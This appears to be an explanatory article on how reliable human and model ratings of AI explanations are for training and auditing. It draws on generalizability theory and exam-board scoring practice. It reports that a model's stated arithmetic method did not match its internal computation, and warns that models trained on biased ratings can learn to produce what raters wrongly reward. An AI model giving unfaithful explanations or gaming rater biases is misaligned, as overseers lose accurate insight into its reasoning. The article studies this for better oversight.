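# How reliable are human judgments of AI explanations as an oversight signal?

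## What people judge when they rate an AI's explanation

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, can explain their answers, and developers and researchers often ask people to rate those explanations. Developers use the ratings to train models, and auditors use them as evidence of how well a model reasons. How reliable the ratings are for these kinds of oversight depends first on what the raters were judging.

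Suppose a rater sees the question "What is 36 + 59?", a model's answer, 95, and an explanation: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, add the tens to get 9. The rater is asked to score the explanation's quality from 1 to 5. Most people would presumably give it a 5.

The form is invented, but the sum and the explanation are real. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced the computation inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model ran two paths in parallel, one for the rough size of the total and one for its last digit, and combined them. It did not use the longhand method it gave in its explanation. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. Whether the 5 is a mistake depends on what the rater was asked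 to judge.

### Traces, summaries and post-hoc explanations

The text about carrying the 1 is a post-hoc explanation, which the model wrote after its answer to justify it. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is text that a model writes before its final answer. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes the two by what depends on what. For a post-hoc explanation, the model draws an answer $y$ from the question $x$, then draws the explanation $z$ from both, $z \sim p(z \mid x, y)$. For a reasoning trace, the model writes the trace $r$ first and then draws the answer from the question and the trace, $y \sim p(y \mid x, r)$. A post-hoc explanation therefore cannot have caused the answer, whereas a trace could have, though nothing guarantees that the model relied on it.

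Some post-hoc explanations are closer to advocacy. One of the prompts in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) gives a model a question and a predicted answer, and asks it to explain in up to 250 words why the answer is correct, without allowing for the possibility that it is wrong.

Raters often see a summary of a trace instead of the trace. Anthropic's developer documentation states that the thinking text the company returns is always a summary, never the raw chain of thought, and that many of its models return no thinking text by default. Anthropic's guide to the feature says that a different model writes the summary. Anyone rating the summary is therefore judging the work of two models, and the summary can hide disorder in the trace.

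### Four things a score can mean

A high rating could mean that the answer is right (correctness), that no step contains a false claim or a bad inference (validity of the steps), that the text convinces the reader (plausibility), or that the text reflects what led the model to its answer (faithfulness). In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on separating plausibility from faithfulness and criticized many authors for conflating them. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing a plausible explanation as one that seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it is correct or faithful.

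Small changes to the example are enough to pull the four apart. Only the first row below is the real case.

| Explanation of 36 + 59 | Answer right? | Steps valid? | Convincing? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so 95 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6 + 9 = 14, carry the 1, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so 95 | Yes | No | To a hurried reader | No |
| The total is in the low nineties and must end in 5, so 95 | Yes | Yes, if loose | To few people | Roughly |
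| 6 + 9 = 15, write the 5, 3 + 5 = 8, so 85 (from a model that did forget the carry) | No | No | To a hurried reader | Yes |

The account with the low nineties in it is the closest to what Haiku did, and it would probably score below the textbook one.

Language models reach right answers through false steps often enough to matter. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions by three leading models to hard physics questions. Of the 154 that reached the right answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. That figure is somewhat uncertain, because the lead author decided 16 of the 24 cases after other reviewers had disagreed or left the matter open. In mathematics, how often a right answer comes with a flawed proof varies a lot by model. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had former International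 Mathematical Olympiad competitors, and others of similar standard, grade more than 5,000 proofs by language models. On one set of problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 reached the right final answer about equally often. When the graders also required a valid proof, Gemini's score dropped by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

Whether an answer is correct doesn't settle whether the reasoning given for it is faithful. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts label reasoning traces from four smaller models. The experts judged 185 of the 790 traces with correct answers unfaithful, and 189 of the 393 with wrong answers faithful. But they couldn't observe the models' internal reasoning, so they relied on signs in the text, such as skipped steps or a one-sided choice of reasons. The textbook account of 36 + 59 shows none of those signs, so they would presumably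 have labeled it faithful.

Explanations lose plausibility less easily than they lose the other three. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports an exam experiment with 38 models in which adding an irrelevant passage to economics questions cut the chance of a correct answer from 62% to 49%, but the responses still included explanations and remained coherent. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that models' explanations of their own answers are plausible by default because of how developers train the models, and that most evaluations test for plausibility.

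Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility whatever they are asked to rate. This is slightly overstated, since a rater can spot an explanation that contradicts the model's own answer. But it holds for the sum, where the rater could not have learned about the two parallel paths from anything on the screen.

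Plausibility and faithfulness may still be related. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility scores from a model rater and a faithfulness measure based on the explaining models' internal activations. The sample was small, and the correlation owed much to larger, better-trained models doing well on both, so it gives little help in choosing between two explanations from the same model. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied small models that flag hate speech and highlight the words behind each verdict. They measured plausibility by how well these highlights matched people's, and faithfulness partly by how far the model's confidence fell when they disturbed the words it had highlighted. On the graded versions of these measures, the setup that best matched people, out of ten listed for an English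 dataset, also had the smallest fall in confidence, and so the lowest faithfulness by that measure.

### Training and audit

In training, a developer turns each score into either a reward, which is a number the model is trained to increase, or a preference label, which records which of two explanations a rater preferred. In an audit, someone uses many scores to support a claim about a model, such as that its proofs are sounder than another model's. Dekoninck and colleagues used one collection of human verdicts for both purposes. They used some verdicts as rewards to train a small model to judge proofs, and its accuracy rose from 71% to 84%. They used others to compare models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.

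Rating errors matter differently in auditing and training. An auditor who wants an average for a whole model can tolerate a lot of random variation in individual scores, provided there are enough scores and the raters were equally strict with each model. In training, each score affects the model directly. Random variation probably slows learning more than it misdirects it, but a consistent error is dangerous because the model can learn to produce whatever raters wrongly reward.

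### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a score would be across raters, items and occasions. Validity is how well a score supports the conclusion drawn from it, which is separate from whether an explanation's steps are valid. Suppose three people rate the carrying explanation on the question "Does this text show how the model got its answer?", and all three give it a 5. They agree perfectly, but they are all wrong. The same scores would have been right if the question had been whether the arithmetic holds up.

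Annotators can also agree without their ratings being informative. In a pilot, Yeadon and colleagues asked six annotators to rate physics solutions on coherence and other criteria. The annotators chose the same coherence score in 92% of their judgements. A score that rarely changes cannot separate good explanations from bad ones, and the team dropped it.

A little algebra shows what extra raters can and cannot fix. Write one rater's score as $X = T + b + e$. Here $T$ is the score that the explanation deserves, $b$ is a shared bias, the same for every rater, and $e$ is a random error that differs from rater to rater, with standard deviation $\sigma$. (Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics, splits the variation in scores further, into variance components for raters, items and so on.) The average of $n$ raters then has an expected squared error of

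$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Adding raters shrinks only the second term. Suppose an explanation deserves a 2 but reads so well that every rater is biased upward by 1.5 points, and that $\sigma = 1$. A single rating is typically off by 1.8 points, the average of four by 1.6 and the average of a hundred by 1.5. The standard error of the average, the usual measure of its precision, falls from 1 with one rater to 0.1 with a hundred, so the hundred raters' average of roughly 3.5 looks very precise.

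The same issue affects real estimates of rater error. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs that Dekoninck and colleagues collected, and they agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs independently with probability $p$, then $0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$, which gives an error rate of 5%. But most of the disagreements arose because one judge had missed a flaw, and when one expert misses a flaw, another may well miss it too. Suppose both judges miss a well-hidden flaw in 10% of the proofs, which then count as agreements. To reach 90.4% agreement overall, the judges would need an independent error rate of about 5.7% on the rest, and each would be wrong on about 15% of all the proofs. The 10% is hypothetical, but we can't rule it out from the agreement rate alone.

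Rater errors include severity, a rater's steady tendency to score lower than other raters; the halo effect, in which an overall impression or one quality influences the ratings of other qualities; and fluency bias, in which smooth, long, confident or well-presented text raises the ratings of its content. Severity differs between people, so adding raters averages it out, but giving the same harsh rater more explanations does not. Halo and fluency bias are more likely to be shared, because all the raters read the same text.

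### What each kind of evidence can show

Agreement studies, in which several people score the same explanations, measure reliability. They show which questions people can answer consistently, but they cannot detect a mistake that everyone makes. In the physics pilot, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right, 86% on whether the solution contained an error, and only 43% on which step went wrong first.

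Researchers can test whether a feature of an explanation affects its score by changing that feature and keeping everything else fixed. Yeadon and colleagues did this with seven AI models that were asked to flag errors in reasoning. They took incorrect solutions and changed only the reference answer shown alongside them, so that it endorsed the wrong conclusion. The share of solutions the models flagged fell by 66 percentage points, to well below its level when they saw no reference answer. The models were supposed to judge the steps, but their verdicts largely followed the reference answer. Whether people make the same mistake needs a separate test. This kind of experiment can measure how much a feature changes the score, but it does not by itself establish what the right score would have been.

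The most direct way to test the validity of ratings is to compare them with a known answer, but this depends on the answer key being right. Yeadon and colleagues closely checked 99 physics questions and found that the official answers to 16 were incorrect or physically impossible. It is harder to make a key for whether each step in an explanation is valid. When their physicists and a separate panel of AI models both named a first false step, they picked the same one about half the time. There is usually no key for faithfulness. Anthropic's researchers obtained one for 36 + 59 by tracing a model's internals, but Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation and that a person needs several hours to work through a prompt of a few dozen words.

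In training experiments, researchers use people's ratings to reward a model, then check independently whether its explanations became more correct or only better liked. Only this kind of evidence covers what happens once a model has adapted to its raters. A bias too small to matter in an audit of today's model could grow under training, and agreement figures collected beforehand would not predict that growth.

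## How generalizability theory separates the sources of disagreement

Suppose two raters read the same explanation, and one gives it a 2 and the other a 4. The first rater may be harsher about everything. Or the two may usually agree, but only the first knows enough physics to see that a step is missing. Or the second may have been in a hurry and would have given it a 3 the next morning. An agreement rate doesn't distinguish these causes, although a developer would deal with them differently, for instance by correcting for the harsh rater's severity or hiring raters who know physics.

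Generalizability theory estimates how much each source contributes to disagreement. Classical test theory, its predecessor in education and psychology, splits a score into a true score and a single error term, which generalizability theory divides further by source. *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), by Lee Cronbach and three colleagues, gave the first comprehensive account of generalizability theory. Robert Brennan, a measurement researcher, has since written several introductions to it.

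### A score as a sum of effects

Brennan (2000), in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, works through data from a science assessment that California ran in 1989–90. Students spent about 15 minutes at each of five stations. At one they tested which materials conduct electricity, and at another they tested lake water to find out why fish were dying. Three raters scored every student's written responses to every task on a scale from 0 to 4.

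Write $X_{ptr}$ for the score that person $p$ gets on task $t$ from rater $r$. The theory treats it as a sum:

$$X_{ptr} = \mu + \nu_p + \nu_t + \nu_r + \nu_{pt} + \nu_{pr} + \nu_{tr} + \nu_{ptr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and each $\nu$ is a departure from what the simpler terms predict. For example, a harsh rater has a negative $\nu_r$. If that rater gives one student a higher score than the rater's severity and the student's general standard would predict, $\nu_{pr}$ is positive for that pair. The model assumes that the effects are uncorrelated, so their variances, called variance components, add up to the variance of a single score.

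| Component | Estimate | Share of total | A large value would mean that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons, $\sigma^2(p)$ | .298 | 29% | some students do better than others overall |
| Tasks, $\sigma^2(t)$ | .092 | 9% | some tasks are harder than others |
| Raters, $\sigma^2(r)$ | .003 | 0.3% | some raters are more severe than others |
| Persons × tasks, $\sigma^2(pt)$ | .493 | 48% | different students do well on different tasks |
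| Persons × raters, $\sigma^2(pr)$ | .000 | 0% | raters rank the students differently |
| Tasks × raters, $\sigma^2(tr)$ | .002 | 0.2% | raters rank the tasks' difficulty differently |
| Residual, $\sigma^2(ptr)$ | .148 | 14% | scores vary in ways that none of the above explains |

Taking square roots converts these variances back into points on the scale. The standard deviation was only about 0.05 points for the raters' severities but 0.7 points for the interaction between students and tasks, so a student's result depended heavily on which tasks they were given. Brennan reports that this pattern is typical of performance assessments, and suggests that raters mattered so little here because they were well trained and had well-defined scoring criteria.

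### From a G-study to a D-study

The estimates in the table come from a generalizability study, or G-study. Ideally, every rater in a G-study scores every response, because otherwise some of the variance components can't be estimated separately. A decision study, or D-study, then uses the components to predict, without new ratings, how reliable average scores would be with different numbers of tasks and raters.

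The prediction assumes that each student's score is an average over $n_t$ tasks and $n_r$ raters. Variance components that involve tasks but not raters are divided by $n_t$, those that involve raters but not tasks by $n_r$, and those that involve both by $n_t n_r$. The person component doesn't shrink, because it is what the assessment is meant to measure.

Which of the other components count as error depends on the decision. If the purpose is to rank students, only the interactions that involve persons matter:

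$$\sigma^2(\delta) = \frac{\sigma^2(pt)}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2(pr)}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2(ptr)}{n_t n_r}.$$

This is the relative error variance. A harsh rater who scores everyone lowers everyone's score by the same amount and leaves the ranking alone. But that rater could fail a student who deserved to pass, so when scores have to meet a fixed standard, the severity of raters and the difficulty of tasks count as error too. The absolute error variance includes them:

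$$\sigma^2(\Delta) = \sigma^2(\delta) + \frac{\sigma^2(t)}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2(r)}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2(tr)}{n_t n_r}.$$

Each error variance has its own coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1. The generalizability coefficient is for rankings, and the dependability coefficient is for fixed standards:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2(p)}{\sigma^2(p) + \sigma^2(\delta)}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2(p)}{\sigma^2(p) + \sigma^2(\Delta)}.$$

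With the California components, they come out as follows.

| Tasks | Raters | Scores per student | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | .32 | .29 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | .35 | .32 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | .73 | .70 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | .82 | .80 |

Using ten tasks with one rater works better than using five tasks with three raters, and it takes a third fewer scores. Paying for more raters would have been nearly a waste of money because the raters already agreed.

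That agreement would itself have been misleading. When two raters score the same single task, the student-by-task component raises or lowers both of their scores together, so it looks like signal. In these data the two sets of scores would correlate at about

$$\frac{.298 + .493}{.298 + .493 + .148} = .84.$$

Yet one rater's score on one task has a generalizability coefficient of only .32. The raters could agree perfectly that a student did well on the lake water, and the same student could still do badly on the rocks. Brennan concludes that correlations of this kind are almost always too high as estimates of how well a score describes a person. An auditor could make the same mistake by asking raters to compare several models' explanations for one question. Close agreement would show that the raters judged those explanations consistently, but little about which model explains better in general.

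A D-study also requires a decision about what the scores should generalize to. A universe is the set of conditions that an investigator would accept, such as all suitable raters or all suitable tasks, and a person's universe score is the average score they would get across it. Each type of condition, such as raters, is called a facet. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) illustrates the choice with made-up data from a writing test with three essay prompts and two raters. The generalizability coefficient is .74 if the investigator wants to know how students would do on other prompts as well, and .88 if the investigator would always use the same three prompts. It is higher in the second case because the investigator is making a narrower claim from the same data.

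The same goes for who counts as a suitable rater. In Brennan's module, one investigator might accept only college instructors with doctorates in English, and another might want high school teachers. For explanations of physics problems, the equivalent choice is between physicists and members of the public. The theory doesn't determine which choice is right, though the meaning of the universe score depends on which raters are chosen.

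### One explanation, or a whole model

Raters of AI explanations are unlikely to be as uniform as California's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four raters each score the same 200 explanations from 1 to 5, and that each explanation answers a different question. Tasks then drop out of the model as a separate facet, which leaves explanations ($e$), raters ($r$) and a residual:

$$X_{er} = \mu + \nu_e + \nu_r + \nu_{er}.$$

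Suppose the residual variance, which remains after allowing for each explanation's average score and each rater's severity, is .50, and the explanations' four-rater averages have a variance of .525. Averaging over four raters leaves a quarter of the residual variance, or .125, in those averages, so the explanations themselves account for $.525 - .125 = .40$. The same kind of subtraction, applied to the raters' averages, gives a rater component of .10. The three components add to 1, so a single score has a standard deviation of one point.

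In training, each explanation gets its own reward or preference label, so the object of measurement is one explanation. The generalizability coefficient with $n$ raters is

$$\frac{.40}{.40 + .50/n},$$

which is .44 with one rater, .71 with three and .80 with five. Researchers often treat .80 as good enough, so on this measure five raters would do.

These figures assume that the same people rate all the explanations. Developers who collect ratings at scale may instead send each explanation to whoever is free. A good explanation can then score lower than a worse one merely because it went to a harsher rater, so the rater component counts as error even for a ranking, and the coefficients fall to .40, .67 and .77. A preference label avoids this problem because one person sees both explanations and that person's severity cancels out.

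The residual of .50 includes both lasting disagreement, where a rater would give the same unusual score again, and momentary disagreement. Separating the two requires raters to score some explanations twice. Adding raters reduces both, but asking the same rater again reduces only the momentary part.

In an audit, the object of measurement is usually a model. Generalizability theory allows this. Brennan's module notes that evaluators sometimes use school classes, rather than individual students, as the object. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) studies benchmarks scored by model raters and takes AI systems as the object. Anand argues that studies that take single items as the object assess the quality of annotation, while benchmark users want to know about the systems.

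The change turns some of the signal into error. To continue the invented example, suppose several models each explain their answers to the same questions, and the .40 for explanations splits into .06 for lasting differences between models, .10 for differences between questions and .24 for the interaction of the two. The interaction arises because a model may explain its answer to one question well and its answer to the next badly. This .24 was part of the signal for training, since the developer wants to reward the good explanation and not the bad one, but for an audit it is error that the auditor has to average away over many questions.

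Suppose also that .02 of the residual comes from raters who favor particular models, and that the other .48 is specific to single ratings. One rater's score for one explanation would then have a coefficient of less than .08 as a measure of the model that wrote it. Three raters who each scored 50 explanations per model would raise it to .80. But an auditor who relied on a single rater could never exceed

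$$\frac{.06}{.06 + .02} = .75,$$

however many questions the models answered. Anand derives this ceiling from the standard formulas. More questions shrink every error term except the interaction between models and raters, and only more raters can shrink that.

### Shared bias counts as signal

Now suppose that .15 of the .40 comes from fluency rather than quality, because all the raters like fluent text and some explanations are more fluent than others. Only the remaining .25 of the variance reflects real quality. To keep the sums simple, suppose too that fluency and quality are unrelated.

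Nothing in the G-study changes. The raters still agree as much as they did before, so the estimated components are still .40, .10 and .50, and five raters still give a generalizability coefficient of .80. What changes is the correlation between the average score and real quality:

$$\sqrt{\frac{.25}{.40 + .50/n}}.$$

| Raters per explanation | Generalizability coefficient | Correlation with real quality |
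|---|---|---|
| 1 | .44 | .53 |
| 3 | .71 | .66 |
| 5 | .80 | .71 |
| No limit | 1.00 | .79 |

A coefficient of .80 would imply a correlation with quality of $\sqrt{.80}$, or .89, if there were no shared bias. The shared bias lowers the correlation to .71, and adding raters could not raise it above $\sqrt{.25/.40} = .79$.

This follows from the definition of the universe score, which is the average over all acceptable raters. In the earlier notation, $X = T + b + e$, it is $T + b$, the deserved score plus the shared bias. If $b$ were the same for every explanation as well as every rater, it would become part of the overall average $\mu$. All the scores would be too high by the same amount, so the ranking would not change and no variance component would show the bias. If $b$ is larger for some explanations than for others, its variance becomes part of the component for explanations. A stronger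 shared bias of this kind therefore raises the generalizability coefficient.

Audits have the same problem, but there it is harder to average out. If one model consistently writes more polished explanations than its competitors, its ratings rise on every question and with every rater. The bias then becomes part of the variance component for models, so adding questions or raters will not remove it.

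A different design can expose the bias by varying its cause. Suppose that an editor rewrites each explanation several times, keeping the claims and steps but changing the polish, and that raters score the different versions. Wording is now a facet. If the rewritten versions differ in fluency as much as the original explanations did, the G-study will find a component of .25 for content and one of .15 for wording. The coefficient for the content of an explanation, with five raters and one version, is then

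$$\frac{.25}{.25 + .15 + .50/5} = .50.$$

That is the square of .71, so the coefficient now matches the squared correlation with real quality. Averaging over four versions would cut the wording component from .15 to about .04, which adding raters cannot do.

But this works only for causes that researchers have thought to vary. A flaw that only physicists notice will not show up as disagreement if every rater is a member of the public. If half the raters are physicists, the two groups will disagree, and someone will have to decide which group to believe. Fluency is also probably correlated with quality in practice, since people who understand a subject often explain it more clearly. Where they are correlated, the ratings will track quality better than .71 suggests, but the two influences will be harder to separate.

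### Model raters as a test case

Model raters are cheap enough that each can score every item several times, which is rarely practical with people. That makes large G-studies easy to run, and researchers published several in 2026. Their figures describe model raters and can't be used as estimates for people, but the problem has the same structure for both.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three model raters judge whether 141 responses from four leading models were safe, using prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. The choice of model rater accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreement between the model raters about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5% on its own, but it affected some model raters differently from others,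 which added 12.4%. In this application and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors, which leave out these sources of variance, were 53–70% smaller than Messing's corrected ones.

Collecting more data can make such overconfidence worse. Messing had model raters judge 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' responses. The goal was to estimate the average verdict across three model raters and five versions of the instructions. A 95% confidence interval based on one model rater and one version had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 it contained that average only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around one rater's verdicts. Averaging over all three model raters and all five versions also raised agreement with the human votes, from 67.0% to 72.5% when the model raters gave scores from 1 to 5. Messing notes that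 the method measures reliability, not validity.

Severity can vary a great deal between model raters whose rankings are about equally good. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score essays in Portuguese and English. On the Portuguese essays, scored from 0 to 1,000, the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average, and severity made up 16.7% of the total variance. But all the models' scores had correlations with human scores between .47 and .56. Someone who looked only at correlations would have missed the largest rater effect in the study. Sunkavalli also found that asking the same model to score an essay again made its average more stable without making it as accurate as a second trained human.

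Similar severity does not guarantee reliability, either. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), the AI raters differed less in severity than the human raters but had larger interactions between students, tasks and raters. With two tasks and two raters, the generalizability coefficient was .81 for human raters and .71 for AI raters.

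Anand's study is the closest to an audit. It covers nine model raters and 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each). On questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models, the ceiling with a single model rater was .60. When Anand kept only the six current-generation model raters, it rose to .80. The ceiling therefore depends partly on which raters the researcher admits, which is consistent with Brennan's concept of universes.

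The scoring method mattered even more. When the model raters chose the better of two responses, the ceiling rose to .99. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first than when it came second. Anand could measure this bias because the model raters saw each pair in both orders. If the study had always used the same order, the preference for the first response would have looked like a difference between systems.

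The study also shows how easily a source of variation can be hidden by accident. Anand requested every score three times to measure how consistent each model rater was with itself. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were stored copies of the first answer, so the run-to-run component of variation appeared to be zero.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial, compares the two kinds of problem using entirely simulated data, so the true components are known. In the simulation, 120 learners of English write to a professor asking for an extension, and three model raters score each message five times under each of four versions of the instructions. Median agreement beyond chance is .93 across repeated runs of the same model rater with the same instructions. The generalizability coefficient of a single score is .74 when other model raters and other instructions count as possible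 conditions. Repeating that score five times raises the coefficient only to .78, while four scores from two model raters and two versions of the instructions give .88.

Kishore also planted a bias by making the model raters, but not the simulated human raters, give higher scores to longer messages. With all the model raters and instructions averaged together, the coefficient is .93, and the scores correlate at .88 with the average human score. The bias can't be detected from either figure because, as in the example of fluent explanations, it is part of the universe score and makes the messages appear to differ more than they do. Kishore finds it by testing whether the gap between the model and human scores grows with length. The gap grows by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length.

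That check works because Kishore made the human raters' judgments independent of message length. If people also preferred longer messages, the gap would shrink, and if their preference were just as strong, it would disappear. When people rate explanations, there may be no unbiased group to compare them with, in which case researchers would have to vary the length themselves or use explanations with known flaws.

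### Scales, small panels and similar models

The standard calculations treat scores as measurements on an even scale, so that the step from 2 to 3 means as much as the step from 4 to 5. Raters may not use the numbers that way. Someone who gives a 5 only to perfect explanations has a much wider gap between 4 and 5 than someone who hands out 5s freely. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, considers the assumption usually defensible when a scale has at least five roughly even categories. The alternative is to model a continuous underlying quality $\eta$ and the thresholds $\tau_k$ at which a rater moves up to each score $k$:

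$$P(X \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\eta - \tau_k)}}.$$

A rater's reluctance to give 5s then appears as a high threshold between 4 and 5. This takes more work but is probably worth doing as a check when many explanations score 1 or 5, since the scale can't show differences beyond its ends.

Small panels cause a more serious problem. A G-study with three raters has only three severities from which to estimate how much raters vary in severity. In Kishore's tutorial, the estimated severity component for three model raters is .077, with a 95% confidence interval from .020 to 4.136, so it is almost useless for predicting how severe a fourth would be. The rater component of .10 in the invented example would be about as uncertain. Even if severities followed a normal distribution and the study measured each one exactly, three raters would give an interval from about .03 to 4, and 30 raters would give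 one from about .06 to .18. Adding explanations wouldn't help, because there would still be only three raters. The residual component is easier to estimate, since every explanation contributes to it, but the disagreement among three people may still not represent how a larger group would disagree.

An audit can also have too few models, because it often compares only a handful. Anand found that even with 42 systems, the uncertainty in the estimated variance between systems was larger than the estimate itself. That variance appears in both the numerator and the denominator of every generalizability coefficient.

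The coefficients also depend on how much the rated objects differ. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), safety calibration, one of the qualities on which raters scored AI models, had a coefficient of only .60. The raters disagreed little, but nearly all the models scored close to the maximum, which left little variation between them to detect. The same raters could produce a much higher coefficient with a more varied set of models, so a coefficient from one study doesn't necessarily apply to another. Error can also differ between populations. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) cites an analysis of a Canadian provincial examination in which essay scores were less generalizable for students who had learned English as a second language than for native speakers. Explanations could show similar differences,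 for instance between easy questions and ones that raters can barely follow, and one coefficient for the whole set would average over them. A rater component also doesn't identify which raters are harsh, and researchers more often use many-facet Rasch models for that.

For these reasons Brennan recommends reporting the components and the error variance along with any coefficient. Anand goes further and makes the smallest detectable difference between two systems the main result. It is approximately

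$$1.96\sqrt{2\sigma^2(\delta)},$$

which doesn't include the poorly estimated variance between systems. In the invented audit with three raters and 50 questions, it comes to about a third of a point on the five-point scale. The generalizability coefficient there was a respectable .80, but if two models' average scores were a quarter of a point apart, the auditor still couldn't say with confidence which one the raters preferred.

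## How exam boards score written answers, and how far their raters agree

Testing organizations have measured for decades how consistently people score written answers, and have built an elaborate procedure to make the scores more consistent. Their results give some idea of how reliable people could be at rating AI explanations, at least if they are well trained and monitored. A study from 1961 shows what can happen without that training and monitoring.

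### Fifty-three readers without a common standard

Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability, using any of nine grades. The readers were distinguished people from six fields: college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers deliberately left the grading uncontrolled to find out how much opinions differed among academics and the educated public.

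The median correlation between two readers was .31. Every paper received at least five of the nine possible grades, and 94% received at least seven. This spread adds little evidence of disagreement beyond the correlation. If the grades had a standard deviation of about two points, a correlation of .31 would mean that readers' grades scattered around each paper's average with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. With that much scatter, 53 grades will usually cover most of a nine-point scale.

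More than half of the variability in the grades was random or came from the preferences of individual readers. In the rest, Diederich and colleagues found a substantial core of agreement about the papers' general merit. They also used factor analysis to look for groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together, and found five "schools of thought" that accounted for most of the systematic differences in standards. These schools can't simply have been the readers' professions, because lawyers, for example, agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with other lawyers.

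If .31 is roughly the average correlation between readers, the average grade of nine readers would have a generalizability coefficient of about .80 for ranking the papers. But that average would combine the standards of different schools of thought, in proportions that depend on who happened to be on the panel. Choosing all nine readers from one school of thought would raise their agreement without making their grades any more correct.

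### The scoring procedure, step by step

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which published the 1961 study, describes how to control such disagreement in *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021). MCAS (2017) gives the detailed rules for scoring Massachusetts's state tests, the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System.

Scoring starts with a rubric, which describes what an answer needs for each score. Some rubrics are much more concrete than others. One example in the ETS guide gives 2 points for accurately presenting two pieces of evidence and 1 point for presenting one. Another gives a 5 to a response that "conveys meaning clearly" and a 4 to one that "somewhat conveys meaning", which leaves far more to the rater's judgment.

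Experts then choose real answers, called anchor responses, to show raters what each score looks like. In Massachusetts, state education department staff decided the score of each anchor response at a meeting with the scoring contractor. Each question had 12 or 13 anchor responses, and the contractor could not change them without the department's consent. ETS also recommends including atypical answers, so that raters know how to handle them.

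Raters train on one question at a time. According to the Massachusetts education department's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, they have to answer the question themselves. Under the 2017 rules, a trainer went through the anchor responses and explained each score. Raters then scored practice responses on their own before hearing the official scores. The practice set could include awkward cases, such as an answer that was excellent in one respect and very poor in another.

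Raters then took a qualifying test of ten responses. To pass, they had to match the official score on at least 70% of the responses and come within one point on at least 90%. Those who failed got more training and a second set of responses, and those who failed again could not score that question. Team leaders whose own scores could count had to match the official score exactly on 80% of the responses.

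With only ten responses, some weak raters will pass by luck. Someone who matches the official score only 60% of the time in the long run has a 38% chance of matching at least seven out of ten. With two attempts, the chance rises to 62%, if the retraining has no effect and we ignore the rule about coming within one point. Testing organizations therefore need to keep checking raters after they qualify.

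MCAS raters began each day after their first on a question by scoring five responses whose scores experienced staff had already agreed, and they had to match at least four of those scores exactly. Supervisors retrained anyone who fell short and decided when that person could start. Over a full day, a team leader also rescored at least ten of each rater's responses per question. If a rater finished the day below the 70% and 90% standards, supervisors voided that shift's scores and sent the responses to other raters. A rater who failed again after two rounds of retraining could no longer score that question.

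The ETS guide recommends mixing reference-scored responses into raters' ordinary work where possible. In its two case studies, every 20th or every 10th response was reference-scored. The guide also describes a yearly check for drift, a gradual change in raters' standards. Raters rescored 2,000 responses from the previous three years without knowing which responses were old. Staff investigated if responses that had originally earned a given score, such as a 2, now averaged more than a quarter of a point higher or lower.

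Some responses go to two raters who can't see each other's scores. *The Quest for Consistency*, by Measurement Incorporated, a company that scores tests for states, puts the usual share at 10–20%. In 2017, Massachusetts did this for every high school answer but for only 10% of answers in grades 3–8. When the two raters differed by more than one point, a team leader also scored the response.

Other programs settle disagreements differently. *Where Student Teachers Struggle* lists five methods: averaging the scores, combining them with a third rater's, keeping whichever score is closest to the third rater's, replacing them with an expert's, and having the raters discuss the response. In an ETS case study, a person and a computer scored each response, and a second person also scored it if the first two scores differed by more than one point. The program then averaged all three scores, because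 its analysis of past disagreements suggested this was more accurate than the alternatives.

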